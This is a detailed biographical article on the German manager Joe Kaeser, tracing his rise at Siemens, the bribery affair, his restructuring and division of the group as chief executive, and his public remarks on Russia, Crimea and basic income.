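# Joe Kaeser: his career at Siemens, Siemens Energy and Daimler Truck

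## From business studies in Regensburg to finance chief of Siemens, 1957–2013

Joe Kaeser (born Josef Käser on 23 June 1957) is a German manager who joined the engineering group Siemens in 1980, became its finance chief in 2006 and led it as chief executive from 2013 to 2021. He has also chaired the supervisory boards of Siemens Energy and the lorry maker Daimler Truck. Siemens, one of Germany's largest companies, went through two upheavals during his career: a bribery affair that broke six months after he became finance chief, and the group's later division into separate companies, which he led. As chief executive he also took public positions on politics, climate and automation, saying in 2016 that automation makes a kind of basic income unavoidable.

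### Siemens and its two boards

Siemens dates from 1847. By the time Kaeser arrived, it was a conglomerate of largely unrelated businesses, and telephone equipment was among the biggest. In 1980 Siemens brought out a digital exchange, which connects calls in a public telephone network. In *Führen im digitalen Zeitalter*, a speech on leadership in the digital age, Kaeser (2016) recalled that this product made Siemens the world market leader in less than ten years, and that telecommunications had once brought in more than a quarter of the group's sales. To explain how Siemens lost the business, he repeated a piece of company lore. In the late 1980s, some young men from Silicon Valley came to Munich to seek money for Cisco, a start-up that wanted to carry telephone calls over the internet. The Siemens staff listened briefly and concluded that it would never work. Kaeser's moral was that successful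 companies grow complacent.

Even after that decline, Siemens had revenue of more than €87 billion and some 475,000 employees in fiscal 2006, with business in 190 countries and products ranging from power plants and trains to light bulbs (Siemens, 2008).

German stock companies divide power between two boards. The managing board (Vorstand) consists of the executives who run the company day to day, led by the chief executive. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints those executives, oversees them and can dismiss them. In large companies, half of its members represent employees. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has compared the supervisory board to an American board of directors, though with less power of oversight. Kaeser first served on a managing board and later chaired supervisory boards.

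### From components to corporate strategy, 1980–2006

Kaeser comes from Arnbruck, in the Bavarian Forest. He studied business administration at the university of applied sciences in Regensburg, now called OTH Regensburg, then went straight to the Siemens division that made electronic components and semiconductors. He worked on what Siemens called the commercial side. The company paired commercial managers, responsible for budgets and finance, with technical managers, responsible for sales and operations, and many transactions needed signatures from both.

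In 1987 he moved to Malaysia, where Siemens had a components business in Malacca, and headed business administration projects there until 1988. From 1990 he was vice president for business administration in the opto-semiconductors division, which made chips that emit or detect light.

Sources differ on when he went to California. According to most biographical accounts, he started in 1994 as finance chief of Siemens Components in Cupertino, later became chief executive of the American subsidiary, and also held a post at Siemens Microelectronics in San Jose. European CEO's *Joe Kaeser*, a 2014 profile, gives 1995 and mentions only the San Jose post. The earlier date looks better supported, because Kaeser has said he lived in Silicon Valley for five years, which fits a stay from 1994 to 1999, and because the profile is also inconsistent about when he joined Siemens, giving both 1980 and 1987.

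In 1999 he returned to the group's central finance department. He worked on a company-wide system for managing the performance of the businesses, helped prepare Siemens's listing in New York and moved the group's accounts to US GAAP, the American accounting rules. The shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 12 March 2001. From that day Siemens was subject to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law that bars companies from bribing foreign officials and requires them to keep accurate books.

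Kaeser returned to an operating business in April 2001 as finance chief of the mobile communications group, a post he held until September 2004. He dealt mainly with the risk in the group's loans to customers and with working capital, the money tied up in stock and unpaid bills. He then became chief strategy officer of Siemens. He helped Klaus Kleinfeld, chief executive from January 2005, design and carry out a restructuring programme called Fit4More, and worked on aligning the company's businesses with long-term global trends.

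Kaeser joined the managing board as finance chief on 1 May 2006. He succeeded Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, who had held the post since 1998 and stepped down more than a year before his contract ended, as the magazine CFO reported. According to Evertiq's *Siemens appoints new board members* (2006), a supervisory board committee proposed Kaeser, and the full board was to vote on 26 April.

### Finance chief during the bribery affair

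In his first months as finance chief, Kaeser helped arrange a joint venture combining the telecoms-network units of Siemens and Nokia, oversaw Siemens's largest bond sale in the United States, and converted its accounts again, this time to international standards. On 15 November 2006, police raided the company's Munich offices looking for evidence of bribery.

The bribery that investigators uncovered was old and widespread. Until 1999 German law did not prohibit bribes to foreign officials and even allowed companies to deduct them from tax. According to the US charges, which Siemens summarised in its 2008 statement, the company had kept "cash desks" in its offices where employees could withdraw up to a million euros at a time. When Germany outlawed foreign bribery in 1999, and again when the New York listing made Siemens subject to American law, managers changed their methods and kept paying.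 They signed contracts with "consultants" who did no real work and passed the money along, or paid through shell companies and off-the-books accounts. Some approved payments on Post-it notes, which they could remove if anyone investigated. The US Department of Justice counted about $1.36 billion in payments through such channels after the listing, of which $805.5 million was intended at least in part as bribes to foreign officials. Projects linked to the payments included identity cards in Argentina, urban transit in Venezuela and a mobile phone network in Bangladesh.

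On 29 November 2006, two weeks after the raid, the head of the supervisory board's audit committee called a crisis meeting in Düsseldorf. Kaeser attended as finance chief, along with the chair of the supervisory board, the chief compliance officer, the head of financial reporting and two outside auditors. They agreed that Siemens needed an internal investigation directed by a body separate from operational management. The audit committee chose the American law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which had never worked for Siemens. Kaeser and the general counsel signed the letter of engagement on 15 December, but the lawyers reported to the audit committee and later to a new compliance committee of the supervisory board, so the executives had no control over the findings.

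The investigation lasted two years. Debevoise and the accounting firm Deloitte held 1,750 interviews and analysed 38 million financial transactions. They consulted the works council, the elected body that represents employees to management, on how to question staff. From October 2007 Siemens offered an amnesty to employees below the senior ranks, which brought forward witnesses who had kept silent or lied. By October 2008 the two firms had cost Siemens €553 million.

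In October 2007 Siemens agreed to pay €201 million, about $287 million, to close the Munich case against its telecommunications group. Only €1 million of that was a fine and the rest was surrendered profit, according to the German trade paper Computerwoche. On 15 December 2008 Siemens reached a larger settlement with the American and Munich authorities. Foley & Lardner (2008), a US law firm, put the American share at $800 million, by far the highest penalty under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act up to then. Siemens and its subsidiaries in Argentina, Venezuela and Bangladesh pleaded guilty in the criminal case. In the SEC's separate case, Siemens neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The 2007 and 2008 settlements totalled more than $1.6 billion, which leaves over $500 million for the second Munich settlement. Siemens' *Past successfully and systematically addressed* (2009) gave a total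 of about €1.2 billion.

The top of the company changed almost completely. Heinrich von Pierer, chief executive until 2005 and then chair of the supervisory board, resigned in April 2007. Kleinfeld announced the same month that he would not renew his contract. The investigation had not implicated him, but the supervisory board had pressed him to go, according to Marketplace's *Siemens CEO calls it quits* (2007). In July 2007 Peter Löscher, an Austrian from the American drug maker Merck & Co., became the first chief executive Siemens had hired from outside. By December 2008 none of the eleven people on the managing board in April 2006 still worked at Siemens. Kaeser was not one of them, because he joined the board on 1 May 2006. In December 2009 nine of eleven former members of the managing and supervisory boards settled with the company over claims that they had neglected their supervisory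 duties.

Prosecutors never charged Kaeser. Business Report's *Siemens puts graft scandal to rest, focuses on recovery* (2010), a profile from the Bloomberg news agency, reported that an independent investigation had found no involvement on his part. Kaeser told Bloomberg that he had at first been under suspicion as a member of management. In 2008, *CFO* reported, Debevoise told the compliance committee that it had found no substantive allegations that would prevent ratification of the conduct of the managing board then in office. A statement by Munich prosecutors in May 2008 carries more weight, because Debevoise was working for Siemens. The prosecutors said that they had no evidence to support criminal charges against von Pierer and that an inquiry into lapses of supervision by former officials would continue. They added that no current executive or board member was a target, according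 to Reuters' *Siemens ex-CEO faces no criminal charges in probe*.

The finance department did much of the repair work. Kaeser told *CFO* in June 2007 that Siemens had been running some 5,000 decentralised accounts. His department put all payments worldwide through one system and required every debt to be recorded in the books before it could be paid, which stopped managers from paying first and justifying the payment afterwards. Siemens also made every finance officer in the group answer directly or indirectly to Kaeser, whereas subsidiaries and divisions had previously had more independence. He also helped to review and correct the company's books back to 1999. In 2010 he called the affair "a very dark chapter" and said it was probably a blessing that Siemens "got caught then".

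### The financial crisis and the sale of businesses

While the bribery cases were closing, the world economy went into recession. Siemens had little trouble raising money, which Kaeser credited to its old rule against financing long-term assets with short-term loans. Companies that broke this rule had to find new lenders in 2008, when the money markets froze. Siemens had no bonds due in 2010 and €3.55 billion due in 2011. Löscher had grouped the businesses into industry, energy and healthcare and replaced half of the top hundred executives. Operating profit in the three divisions rose in fiscal 2009 although revenue and orders fell, and by April 2010 the share price had climbed 71 percent in twelve months, against 44 percent for the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Kaeser was still cautious about the recovery and expected revenue to return to its 2008 level in 2011 at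 the earliest.

Siemens also gave up two of its traditional businesses in the summer of 2013. In early July it agreed to sell Nokia its 50 percent stake in Nokia Siemens Networks, the venture Kaeser had helped set up seven years earlier. The sale ended what remained of Siemens's telephone-network business. That same month, Siemens listed the lighting maker Osram on the stock exchange through a spin-off, giving Osram shares to its own shareholders.

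### The missed margin target and the removal of Löscher

Neither step cured the weakness that ended Löscher's time in office, which was that Siemens earned less on its sales than its rivals did. In late 2012 Löscher launched a programme, "Siemens 2014", to save €6 billion in two years and lift the profit margin of the main divisions from 9.5 percent to at least 12 percent by fiscal 2014. The plan depended on revenue growing again, at least moderately, but revenue fell. In May 2013, after a quarter in which revenue was down 7 percent, Siemens trimmed its profit forecast for the year.

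Siemens issued the second profit warning, a notice that a company's earnings will fall short of its forecast, on the afternoon of 25 July. Siemens (2013) announced that it no longer expected to reach 12 percent, "mainly due to lower market expectations". IndustryWeek's *Siemens Names New CEO to End Leadership Turmoil* reported that analysts at Deutsche Bank asked which markets the company meant, since it was active in so many. Siemens had caused part of the trouble itself. Fox Business' *Siemens Taps CFO to Succeed Ousted CEO Loescher* listed bungled acquisitions, charges for delayed projects and too much attention to sales growth. The quarter's results partly support this, since the energy division alone took a €91 million charge to inspect and refit wind turbine blades. However, the costs of the savings programme reduced profit the most.

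Löscher wanted to stay. In an interview published on Saturday 27 July, he said that his contract ran until 2017 and that Siemens "more than ever needs a captain", according to The Local. That evening the company announced that the supervisory board would decide on his early departure the following Wednesday.

Accounts of the decision on 31 July do not quite match. Siemens (2013) said that Löscher resigned "by mutual consent" and that the supervisory board voted unanimously for the change. Fox Business reported that most members, and so presumably not all, had voted to dismiss him. Two people familiar with the matter had already told reporters that a majority of the 20 members favoured Kaeser, according to IBTimes UK's *Siemens CEO To Leave Following Profit Warning*. The board may have disagreed over whether Löscher should go and then approved the agreed terms unanimously. In *Statement of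 the President and CEO of Siemens AG*, Löscher (2013) thanked the board members and employees who had supported him, and wrote that he had concluded during the previous week that the necessary "foundation of trust" was lacking.

When the supervisory board chose Kaeser, he had been with Siemens for 33 years and on the managing board for seven. As finance chief, he had been part of the leadership that set the 12 percent target and missed it. According to *European CEO*, he had also openly disagreed with Löscher's strategy, and defended this to *Der Spiegel* as normal on a board that encourages debate.

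He met the press the same day, still with the title of finance chief. Kaeser (2013), in *Press Conference Third Quarter, Fiscal 2013*, called the 12 percent target "no longer tenable", at least operationally. He cared less about whether the next target was 12 percent or 10 than about closing the gap to competitors with measures that would last beyond 2014. He thanked Löscher for the way Siemens had dealt with the bribery affair, which he thought no insider could have managed. His first priority was to bring calm to the company.

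Kaeser became chief executive on 1 August 2013. He had promised to "largely leave things the way they are" and to report on a revised programme by the autumn. His plans that day did not include splitting the group into separate companies, which became the main work of his term.

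## Reorganising and dividing Siemens as chief executive, 2013–2021

### Vision 2020

Kaeser spent nine months on a new strategy, Vision 2020, and presented it in Berlin on 7 May 2014 with Ralf Thomas, his successor as finance chief. He abolished Löscher's sectors, a layer of management between the managing board and the operating businesses, from 1 October 2014. He also merged 16 divisions into nine and made healthcare a separately managed unit. Siemens (2014) expected these changes to save about €1 billion a year by the end of fiscal 2016. Löscher had set one margin target for the main businesses combined, but Kaeser gave each division its own range based on the profits of its main competitors, such as 5 to 8 percent for wind power and 14 to 20 percent for factory automation.

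Siemens would now invest in electrification, automation and digitalization. Electrification covered equipment that generates and distributes power, while automation covered systems that control factories, trains and buildings. Digitalization meant software and the analysis of data from machines. Kaeser and Thomas (2014), in *Siemens*, expected moderate growth in electrification, 4 to 6 percent a year in automation, and at least 7 to 9 percent in software and data analysis.

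Kaeser explained the link between the three in a November 2015 interview, published by strategy+business as *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser on the Next Industrial Revolution* (2016). A gas turbine is full of sensors, and a utility will pay for analysis of the sensor data that helps it plan maintenance. He said the same approach worked for factories, medical scanners and trains. This was an argument for keeping very different businesses in one company. Less than four years later, he announced that Siemens would part with its energy business.

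Vision 2020 also dealt with businesses that earned too little or did not fit. The ten least profitable brought in about a sixth of revenue in fiscal 2013 and together made no profit. Kaeser promised to fix them or find partners for them, and moved one that built equipment for metal producers into a joint venture led by a Japanese company. He planned to list the hearing-aid business on the stock exchange but sold it instead, and he also sold Siemens's stake in the household appliance maker Bosch-Siemens Hausgeräte. The two sales produced a gain of €3 billion in fiscal 2015.

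By late 2016 Siemens had reached the €1 billion in savings ahead of schedule, and the weak businesses, with sales of €14.5 billion, had an average margin of 3 percent. Kaeser and Thomas (2016), in *Mehrfach angehobene Jahresprognose übertroffen*, also reported that charges for badly run projects came to zero on balance in fiscal 2016. These charges had averaged about €700 million a year from 2007 to 2014, when Kaeser was first finance chief and then chief executive. Siemens did less well on its return on capital employed, which in 2019 was still far below the target of 15 to 20 percent, according to BloombergQuint's *Siemens Boss Stays Well Ahead of the Hedge Funds*.

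### The case for specialised companies

Kaeser's argument against conglomerates started from a rule he stated in May 2014, that businesses without synergies inside Siemens should develop and allocate their resources independently. At first he applied this rule only to the hearing-aid business. His reason for giving healthcare more freedom was instead that its markets and technology were changing in ways that the rest of the group's were not.

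By the end of 2017 Kaeser was calling Siemens a "fleet of ships", each moving under its own power, and saying that old-style conglomerates had no future. "We are not breaking anything up, we are building new companies," he told *Manager Magazin*, in an interview summarised in Reuters' *Siemens CEO sees group as 'fleet of ships'* (2017). He called the idea of listing the factory-automation or energy-management businesses "nonsense". Reuters' *Siemens CEO says breakup is not the goal* reported that he also said in the interview that there need not be only one Siemens and that the healthcare company might outgrow the industrial one.

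Investors had their own reason to want Siemens divided, because they often value a conglomerate at less than its businesses would fetch separately. This gap, known as the conglomerate discount, may arise because outsiders cannot easily see how each business is doing, or because managers use the profits of good businesses to support bad ones. In its commentary, BloombergQuint accepted that conglomerates at their best share innovation, but argued that they too often suffer from "a loss of accountability and enormous central costs". Activist investors had attacked Siemens's largest rival, the American group General Electric (GE), and the Swiss-Swedish group ABB. Kaeser wanted to divide Siemens on his own terms before anyone forced him to.

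In his last speech as chief executive, *A Company in Transformation*, Kaeser (2021) made his strongest claim for the two restructuring programmes. He told shareholders that without them Siemens would still exist, but perhaps with a share price of €10 instead of €130 and half the employees. He did not explain the €10 figure, which seems to refer to GE, whose shares had lost nearly 44 percent since July 2013. But GE's troubles had their own causes, so its decline cannot show what would have happened to an undivided Siemens.

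### Purchases and failed mergers

In April 2014 GE offered €12.35 billion for the energy business of Alstom, a French maker of power equipment and trains. Kaeser tried to block his rival, first proposing that Alstom exchange the business for cash and part of Siemens's train business. In June Siemens made a joint offer with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan, under which Siemens would pay €3.9 billion for the gas turbine business. Siemens raised its bid a few days later, but Alstom and the French government chose GE. Siemens was probably lucky to lose, because demand for large gas turbines collapsed soon afterwards. In 2018 GE wrote off about $22 billion in its power business, much of it connected with the Alstom purchase.

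Kaeser bought other energy companies instead. Just before the Vision 2020 presentation, Siemens agreed to pay about €950 million for a Rolls-Royce business that made small gas turbines and compressors, and €240 million more for access to future technology, according to RTTNews' *Siemens Adopts Vision 2020* (2014). Kaeser also wanted more business from the shale oil and gas boom in North America, where he thought Siemens had missed opportunities. In September 2014 he agreed to buy Dresser-Rand, an American maker of compressors and turbines for the oil and gas industry, for $7.6 billion. Oil then cost nearly $100 a barrel, but by January 2015 the price had fallen below $50 and oil companies were cutting investment.

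Siemens completed the purchase in June 2015. In *Annual Shareholders' Meeting of Siemens AG*, Kaeser (2016) defended it and the Rolls-Royce deal, saying that the synergies were higher than expected. That may be true, but such savings do not make up for a shrunken market, and Siemens had agreed the price when oil was twice as expensive.

Mentor Graphics, an American maker of software for designing computer chips and electronic systems, fitted his strategy better. Siemens announced the $4.5 billion purchase in November 2016 and completed it in March 2017. The group had been buying industrial software companies since 2007, starting with UGS, which made 3D design software for engineers. In fiscal 2016 software and digital services brought in €4.3 billion, 12 percent more than a year earlier. In *Annual Shareholders' Meeting of Siemens AG*, Kaeser (2017) expected Mentor to lift the total clearly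 above €5 billion. His successor has continued in this direction by buying Altair and Dotmatics, as Industriemagazin's *Siemens gegen Siemens* reported in July 2026.

In September 2017, Siemens and Alstom agreed to merge their train businesses. According to the German broadcaster DW, Siemens would own half of the new company, which would be based in France and led by Alstom's chief executive. Kaeser considered a merger of this size consistent with his argument for focus. He objected to combining unrelated businesses, and this deal would have joined two makers of the same products.

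On 6 February 2019 the European Commission prohibited Siemens's proposed merger with Alstom because it would have harmed competition in railway signalling and very high-speed trains. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Mergers*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, the competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager predicted higher prices for both. The Commission seldom prohibits mergers. Vestager (2019), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens*, counted more than 3,000 approvals and seven prohibitions in the previous ten years.

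Siemens (2019) replied that its proposed concessions addressed all of the Commission's concerns, and that Europe needed a company able to face growing competition from outside the EU. The French finance minister promised that he and his German counterpart would propose new merger rules. Siemens kept its train business, which became one of the three main parts of the smaller group Kaeser left behind.

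### Job cuts and the Görlitz plant

As demand for gas turbines fell, Siemens announced in November 2017 that it would cut about 6,900 jobs worldwide, most of them in the power plant business and about half in Germany. It had reported an annual profit of €6.2 billion a week earlier. The company planned to close its factory in Görlitz, a town on the Polish border with few other large employers, where more than 700 people built steam turbines for industry.

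Employees protested in Berlin and other cities, and Martin Schulz, leader of the Social Democrats, called the plan antisocial. In January 2018 about 7,000 people marched through Görlitz. Kaeser gave way on the closure, and in May 2018 Siemens agreed with the works council and the union IG Metall to keep the Görlitz factory open and make it the headquarters of its worldwide industrial steam turbine business. Job cuts elsewhere went ahead. The factory passed to Siemens Energy in 2020.

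In his last speech, Kaeser put the net increase in employment since 2013 at 19,000 jobs on a comparable basis. Employment could rise despite the cuts because Siemens hired in software and other growing fields while it dismissed people who built turbines. The new jobs did little to help turbine workers in eastern Saxony.

### The Healthineers offering

In 2016 Siemens renamed its healthcare business Healthineers, and in November it announced that it would list the business on the stock exchange. Kaeser wanted Healthineers to expand in molecular diagnostics, new forms of therapy and services. With its own shares, Healthineers could raise money for acquisitions without competing with Siemens's turbine and train businesses for the group's funds. A listing would also show what investors thought the business was worth.

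In March 2018 Siemens sold 15 percent of Healthineers, its medical technology business, in an initial public offering that raised about €4.2 billion. It kept the remaining 85 percent. The offer price of €28 a share valued Healthineers at €28 billion, below the likely value of around €40 billion that Reuters had reported in December 2017.

Healthineers' shares then rose, and by February 2021 the company was worth nearly €50 billion. In August 2020 it had agreed to buy Varian, an American maker of radiation therapy equipment for cancer, for $16 billion. This was the largest acquisition in Siemens's history. Healthineers issued new shares to help pay for it, which reduced Siemens's stake to 79 percent and accounts for a small part of the rise in Healthineers' total value. Kaeser said the purchase "wouldn't have been possible as a division in a conglomerate".

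### The spin-off of Siemens Energy

Kaeser announced the separation of the energy business in May 2019, about a year and a half after he had ruled out listing energy management. The reasons for a separation had since grown stronger. DW reported that a growing number of shareholders disliked the fossil fuel business, which was struggling to reach its profit targets, and that Germany had decided to give up coal power by 2038. In fiscal 2019 the energy business had revenue of about €29 billion, a third of the group's total, but an operating profit of only about €1.3 billion before severance costs.

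In an interview for IndustryWeek's *Siemens CEO Seeks to Shake Up Conglomerate With Energy Spinoff* (2019), Kaeser said he wanted to "massively deconsolidate" Siemens's energy business, meaning that Siemens would own too little of it to include its results in the group's accounts. Over time Siemens's stake might fall to 25 percent plus one share, which would still let it block major decisions.

Siemens (2020) set out the terms in May 2020. Its shareholders would receive 55 percent of Siemens Energy, Siemens would keep 35.1 percent, and its pension trust would receive 9.9 percent. Siemens also gave up the control that so large a minority stake might bring by accepting limits on its voting rights, especially in elections to the new company's supervisory board, and a maximum of three representatives on that twenty-member board. One was Kaeser, whom Siemens proposed as chair.

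Shareholders voted at an online meeting on 9 July 2020. According to Siemens (2020), holders of 61.94 percent of the voting capital took part, and those with 99.36 percent of the capital represented voted in favour. The votes in favour came to about 61.5 percent of all voting capital.

Siemens Energy shares began trading in Frankfurt on 28 September 2020. Siemens shareholders automatically received one for every two Siemens shares they held, without paying anything. An investor with 100 Siemens shares kept them and received 50 Siemens Energy shares, worth roughly €1,100 at the opening price of about €22. An investor with 101 received 50 and a half, and had to sell the half share or buy another half through a bank.

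The spin-off alone did not make the investor €1,100 richer, because the Siemens shares no longer included most of the energy business. Siemens also raised no money from it, unlike when it sold shares in Healthineers. Shareholders could gain only if investors valued the two companies more highly apart than together. According to Kaeser, this happened at once. He said Siemens's market value rose by about €7 billion on the first day, and its share price was back at its pre-spin-off level two weeks later. Siemens Energy's shares fell at first under heavy selling and then recovered.

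### Group results and the handover to Busch

Dividing Siemens made Kaeser's results hard to compare from year to year. Revenue grew until 2019 and then appears to fall sharply, because the accounts for fiscal 2020 leave out Siemens Energy. Siemens (2020) put fiscal 2019 revenue without the energy business at €58.5 billion. On that basis, revenue fell by about 2 percent in fiscal 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

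| | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2019, with energy | Fiscal 2020, without energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €75.9 billion | €86.8 billion | €57.1 billion |
| Profit after tax | €4.2 billion | €5.6 billion | €4.2 billion |
| Employees | 362,000 | 385,000 | 293,000 |

Shareholders did well under Kaeser. Siemens' *Leadership succession successfully completed* (2021) put their total return, including dividends, at more than 136 percent from July 2013 to 25 January 2021, compared with 64 percent for the DAX. That is about 12 percent a year, compared with 7 percent for the index. The period starts in the week of the profit warning that led to Löscher's removal and ends close to a record high, so both dates make Kaeser's results look better.

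More than half of the lead over the DAX came after June 2020, when the spin-off was imminent or complete. Until then Siemens had done better than GE but worse than more specialised competitors. IndustryWeek reported that in November 2019 Siemens trailed Schneider Electric of France and Emerson Electric of the United States in both profitability and share price. Kaeser could cite both facts in support of his argument.

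Kaeser planned his departure more carefully than Siemens had planned Löscher's. In September 2019 the supervisory board made Roland Busch deputy chief executive. Busch had been with the group since 1994 and had run its strategy department and its technology. Kaeser called this the first real succession plan in 15 years and offered to stay for two more years if the energy spin-off went wrong. It did not, and Busch took over at the annual meeting on 3 February 2021.

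### Was the division a mistake?

In August 2026 Tobias Bäumler, who chairs the central works council of Siemens, told *Welt am Sonntag* that the separations had been a mistake from the employees' point of view, and that Siemens would be worth even more today with both companies. He said the works council had opposed the division at the time because it was purely about margins. He also criticised Siemens under Kaeser for cultivating separate departments that shared too little data, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Siemens-Betriebsrat kritisiert Kaeser-Umbau*.

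Bäumler has good evidence on margins. Siemens reported a margin of 14.3 percent for its industrial businesses in fiscal 2020, compared with 10.8 percent in fiscal 2016, when energy was included. Adding back the energy business's fiscal 2019 profit and revenue gives a margin of about 11 percent. This calculation is rough, because it mixes two years and slightly different measures of profit, but it suggests that the group as it stood in 2016 had hardly become more profitable overall, and that removing the weakest large business produced most of the reported improvement. "Purely" goes too far, however, because Kaeser also had reasons related to acquisitions and the companies' different markets.

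The claim about value is weaker. A Siemens that still owned all of both companies would have a higher market value, but its shareholders would not necessarily be richer, because those who received Siemens Energy shares in 2020 could keep them and gain from the later rise. Bäumler would need to show that one company would be worth more than the separate companies combined. Share prices from late 2020 and early 2021 suggest it would be worth less, but they cover only a few months of a rising market.

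Bäumler's praise for Busch also fits awkwardly with his criticism of Kaeser. He welcomed a turn under Busch towards technology and away from separating businesses to raise margins. Yet Busch is giving up more of Healthineers, and Thomas discussed its planned spin-off in Börsen-Zeitung's *A well structured handover of the CFO role is important*.

Healthineers would probably have prospered inside the group. Its margin rose by four percentage points to 17.2 percent in the five years before Siemens announced the listing. Siemens still owned most of it after the listing, so its success supports giving a subsidiary its own shares and management much more than it supports complete separation. Healthineers' purchase of Varian is Kaeser's best counterexample. Siemens could have bought Varian itself, but a managing board that also had to pay for the decline of its turbine business might have refused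 to spend $16 billion on cancer treatment.

Siemens Energy is harder to judge. Its recent success owes much to demand for power equipment, which would have benefited a Siemens division too, and a rich parent could more easily have absorbed the losses of its wind company, Siemens Gamesa. But in Kaeser's last years Siemens was cutting turbine jobs and answering to shareholders who disliked fossil fuels, so it might well have sold or shrunk the business before demand returned. Siemens Energy's own strategists seem to share Kaeser's preference for focused businesses. According to an internal document described in Reuters' *Siemens Energy weighs spin-off of 'Transformation of Industry' unit, Manager Magazin reports* in June 2026, separating the division for compressors and steam turbines, the products of Dresser-Rand and Görlitz, would bring higher margins and more value for shareholders.

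## Public statements on automation, politics and climate, 2014–2021

Kaeser commented on politics himself, while most heads of large German companies leave this to their industry associations. Sachgau (2018) noted in *Siemens CEO Warns of Dire Consequences If German Carmakers Fail* that he was doing so more and more. Up to 2017, he joined more of Chancellor Angela Merkel's trips abroad than any other company head. Siemens sold turbines, trains and grid equipment to governments and state-owned companies, so his opinions on foreign policy and climate usually touched on its business.

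### The Putin meeting and the Crimea turbines

Kaeser first met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as chief executive in October 2013. They discussed making more Siemens products in Russia, where the company had opened its first office in 1853, according to Siemens (2013). They next met on 26 March 2014, eight days after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine. At Putin's residence outside Moscow, Kaeser said Siemens planned long-term investment in Russia, and Putin promised to "try to create beneficial conditions", according to The Peninsula's *Siemens plans long-term Russia investment* (2014). Kaeser told journalists, including the Russian state agency TASS, that the German government had known about the visit and had not put pressure on him.

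After his return, Kaeser said on German television that Siemens would not be "overly influenced by short-term turbulences". Sigmar Gabriel, the vice chancellor and economy minister, found the scene in Moscow "a bit off-key". Gabriel did not want economic sanctions either, but he thought Germany had to show Putin that it could not accept his "imperial policy". Many German executives sided with Kaeser. Law in Action's *Why Germany Loves Russia*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, quoted the heads of Adidas, ThyssenKrupp and Deutsche Post, who all questioned the need for sanctions. Kaeser also came under pressure from America. According to Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, the former World Bank president Robert Zoellick reminded Kaeser that Siemens did more business in the United States than in Russia.

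On 7 May, at the presentation of Vision 2020, Kaeser said that he had only meant the phrase to contrast the crisis with the two world wars and should have chosen other words. He still defended the trip, saying it was important "that we talk to each other and not about each other", as The Moscow Times' *Siemens CEO Regrets Calling Ukraine Crisis Short-Term Turbulence* (2014) reported.

Kaeser faced more serious trouble over Crimea three years later. In the summer of 2016 Siemens had delivered four gas turbines to Technopromexport, a Russian state-owned company, for a power plant at Taman in southern Russia. The Taman area is a few kilometres across the water from Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited such deliveries. In July 2017 Siemens said it had credible information that all four turbines had been modified locally and moved to Crimea in breach of its contracts. Merkel's spokesman called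 the delivery "remarkable and completely unacceptable", according to SBS News' *Siemens scales back Russian operations over Crimea sanctions* (2017).

Siemens offered to buy the turbines back and took legal action to have them returned to Taman. It decided to sell its stake in a Russian maker of power plant controls and end a licence agreement with Russian companies. It also suspended deliveries of power equipment to state-controlled customers. In future, its own staff would install such equipment on its foundations so that nobody could divert it. DW reported that the EU put three Russians, including a deputy energy minister, and three companies on its sanctions list.

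UNIAN's *Siemens to change work with Russian customers after Crimean turbine dispute* reports that Kaeser told *Der Spiegel* the affair was "not a trivial offense" and had damaged a relationship of trust built over more than 160 years, but that it would be wrong to condemn the whole country. He maintained that Siemens had been deceived. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, disputed this, arguing that the company had ignored the obvious. Crimea had depended on mainland Ukraine for its energy before 2014, so Russia had a clear motive to bring in turbines. *WirtschaftsWoche* reported that Putin had promised the German foreign minister that the turbines would not go to Crimea. That promise lends some support to Kaeser's account, but it also suggests that somebody in Berlin already feared the turbines would be diverted.

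A commentator for DW recalled Kaeser's "cheerful meeting" with Putin when the turbine affair became public. The meeting may show that he misjudged Putin, but it is not evidence that he knew where the turbines were going. In 2018 Hamburg prosecutors were investigating three Siemens employees based in Russia, according to *Germany* (2018), a note by the law firm Duane Morris. The prosecutors charged five people in 2024. In March 2025 a Hamburg court sent two former Siemens executives to trial and dropped the cases against the other three for insufficient grounds, according to Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting* (2025). No report has identified Kaeser as one of the accused.

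### The basic income remark of November 2016

An unconditional basic income is a regular state payment to everyone, without a means test or a duty to work. The idea was already in the German news in 2016. The Swiss voted on it that June, with 23.1 percent in favour, and supporters in Germany founded a party for it in September. Timotheus Höttges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, and Bernd Leukert, a board member of the software company SAP, had also backed a basic income. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which supports the unconditional version, Leukert argued that it would keep society from splitting into a wealthy minority and a majority whose pay was threatened by digitalization.

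Kaeser had touched on the subject a month earlier, in his October speech on leadership in Hamburg. He called digitalization merciless because companies that add no value drop out of the market. He said many people worried that an algorithm or a robot would take over their work, and that politicians, companies and the media had to take that worry seriously. He wanted all levels of society to benefit from digitalization. But he also complained that hard-working people who create jobs have to defend themselves for earning more than those who call on the state to fix things, and he said effort must be rewarded again. Support for unconditional payments would be surprising from someone with these views.

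On 20 November 2016 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported on Kaeser's appearance at its economic conference in Berlin, under a headline that presented him as arguing for a basic income. He had predicted that a kind of basic income would be "völlig unvermeidlich" (completely unavoidable) because some people would inevitably fall by the wayside, no longer able to keep up with the speed of the world. IG Metall's *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016), a union news page for Siemens employees, quoted both remarks in German.

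Two days after the newspaper's report, the Siemens press office wrote on Twitter that Kaeser did not demand an unconditional basic income, which is paid to everyone regardless of need or willingness to work. According to BIEN's summary of his position, the state must make up for the hardship of people whose jobs suffer from technological progress, but the support need not be unconditional.

Many readers had taken Kaeser to support an unconditional basic income. IG Metall presented the remark that way on 23 November, a day after the clarification. A meeting of Siemens works councils opened in Berlin the same day, with Kaeser among the expected speakers. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* ran a week of articles on basic income, and a spokesman for the new basic income party told BIEN that Kaeser's remarks were a "tipping point" in German media coverage. The correction spread less widely, and Kaspar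 (2018), in slides for the campaign network Attac, still listed Kaeser as demanding "a kind of basic income".

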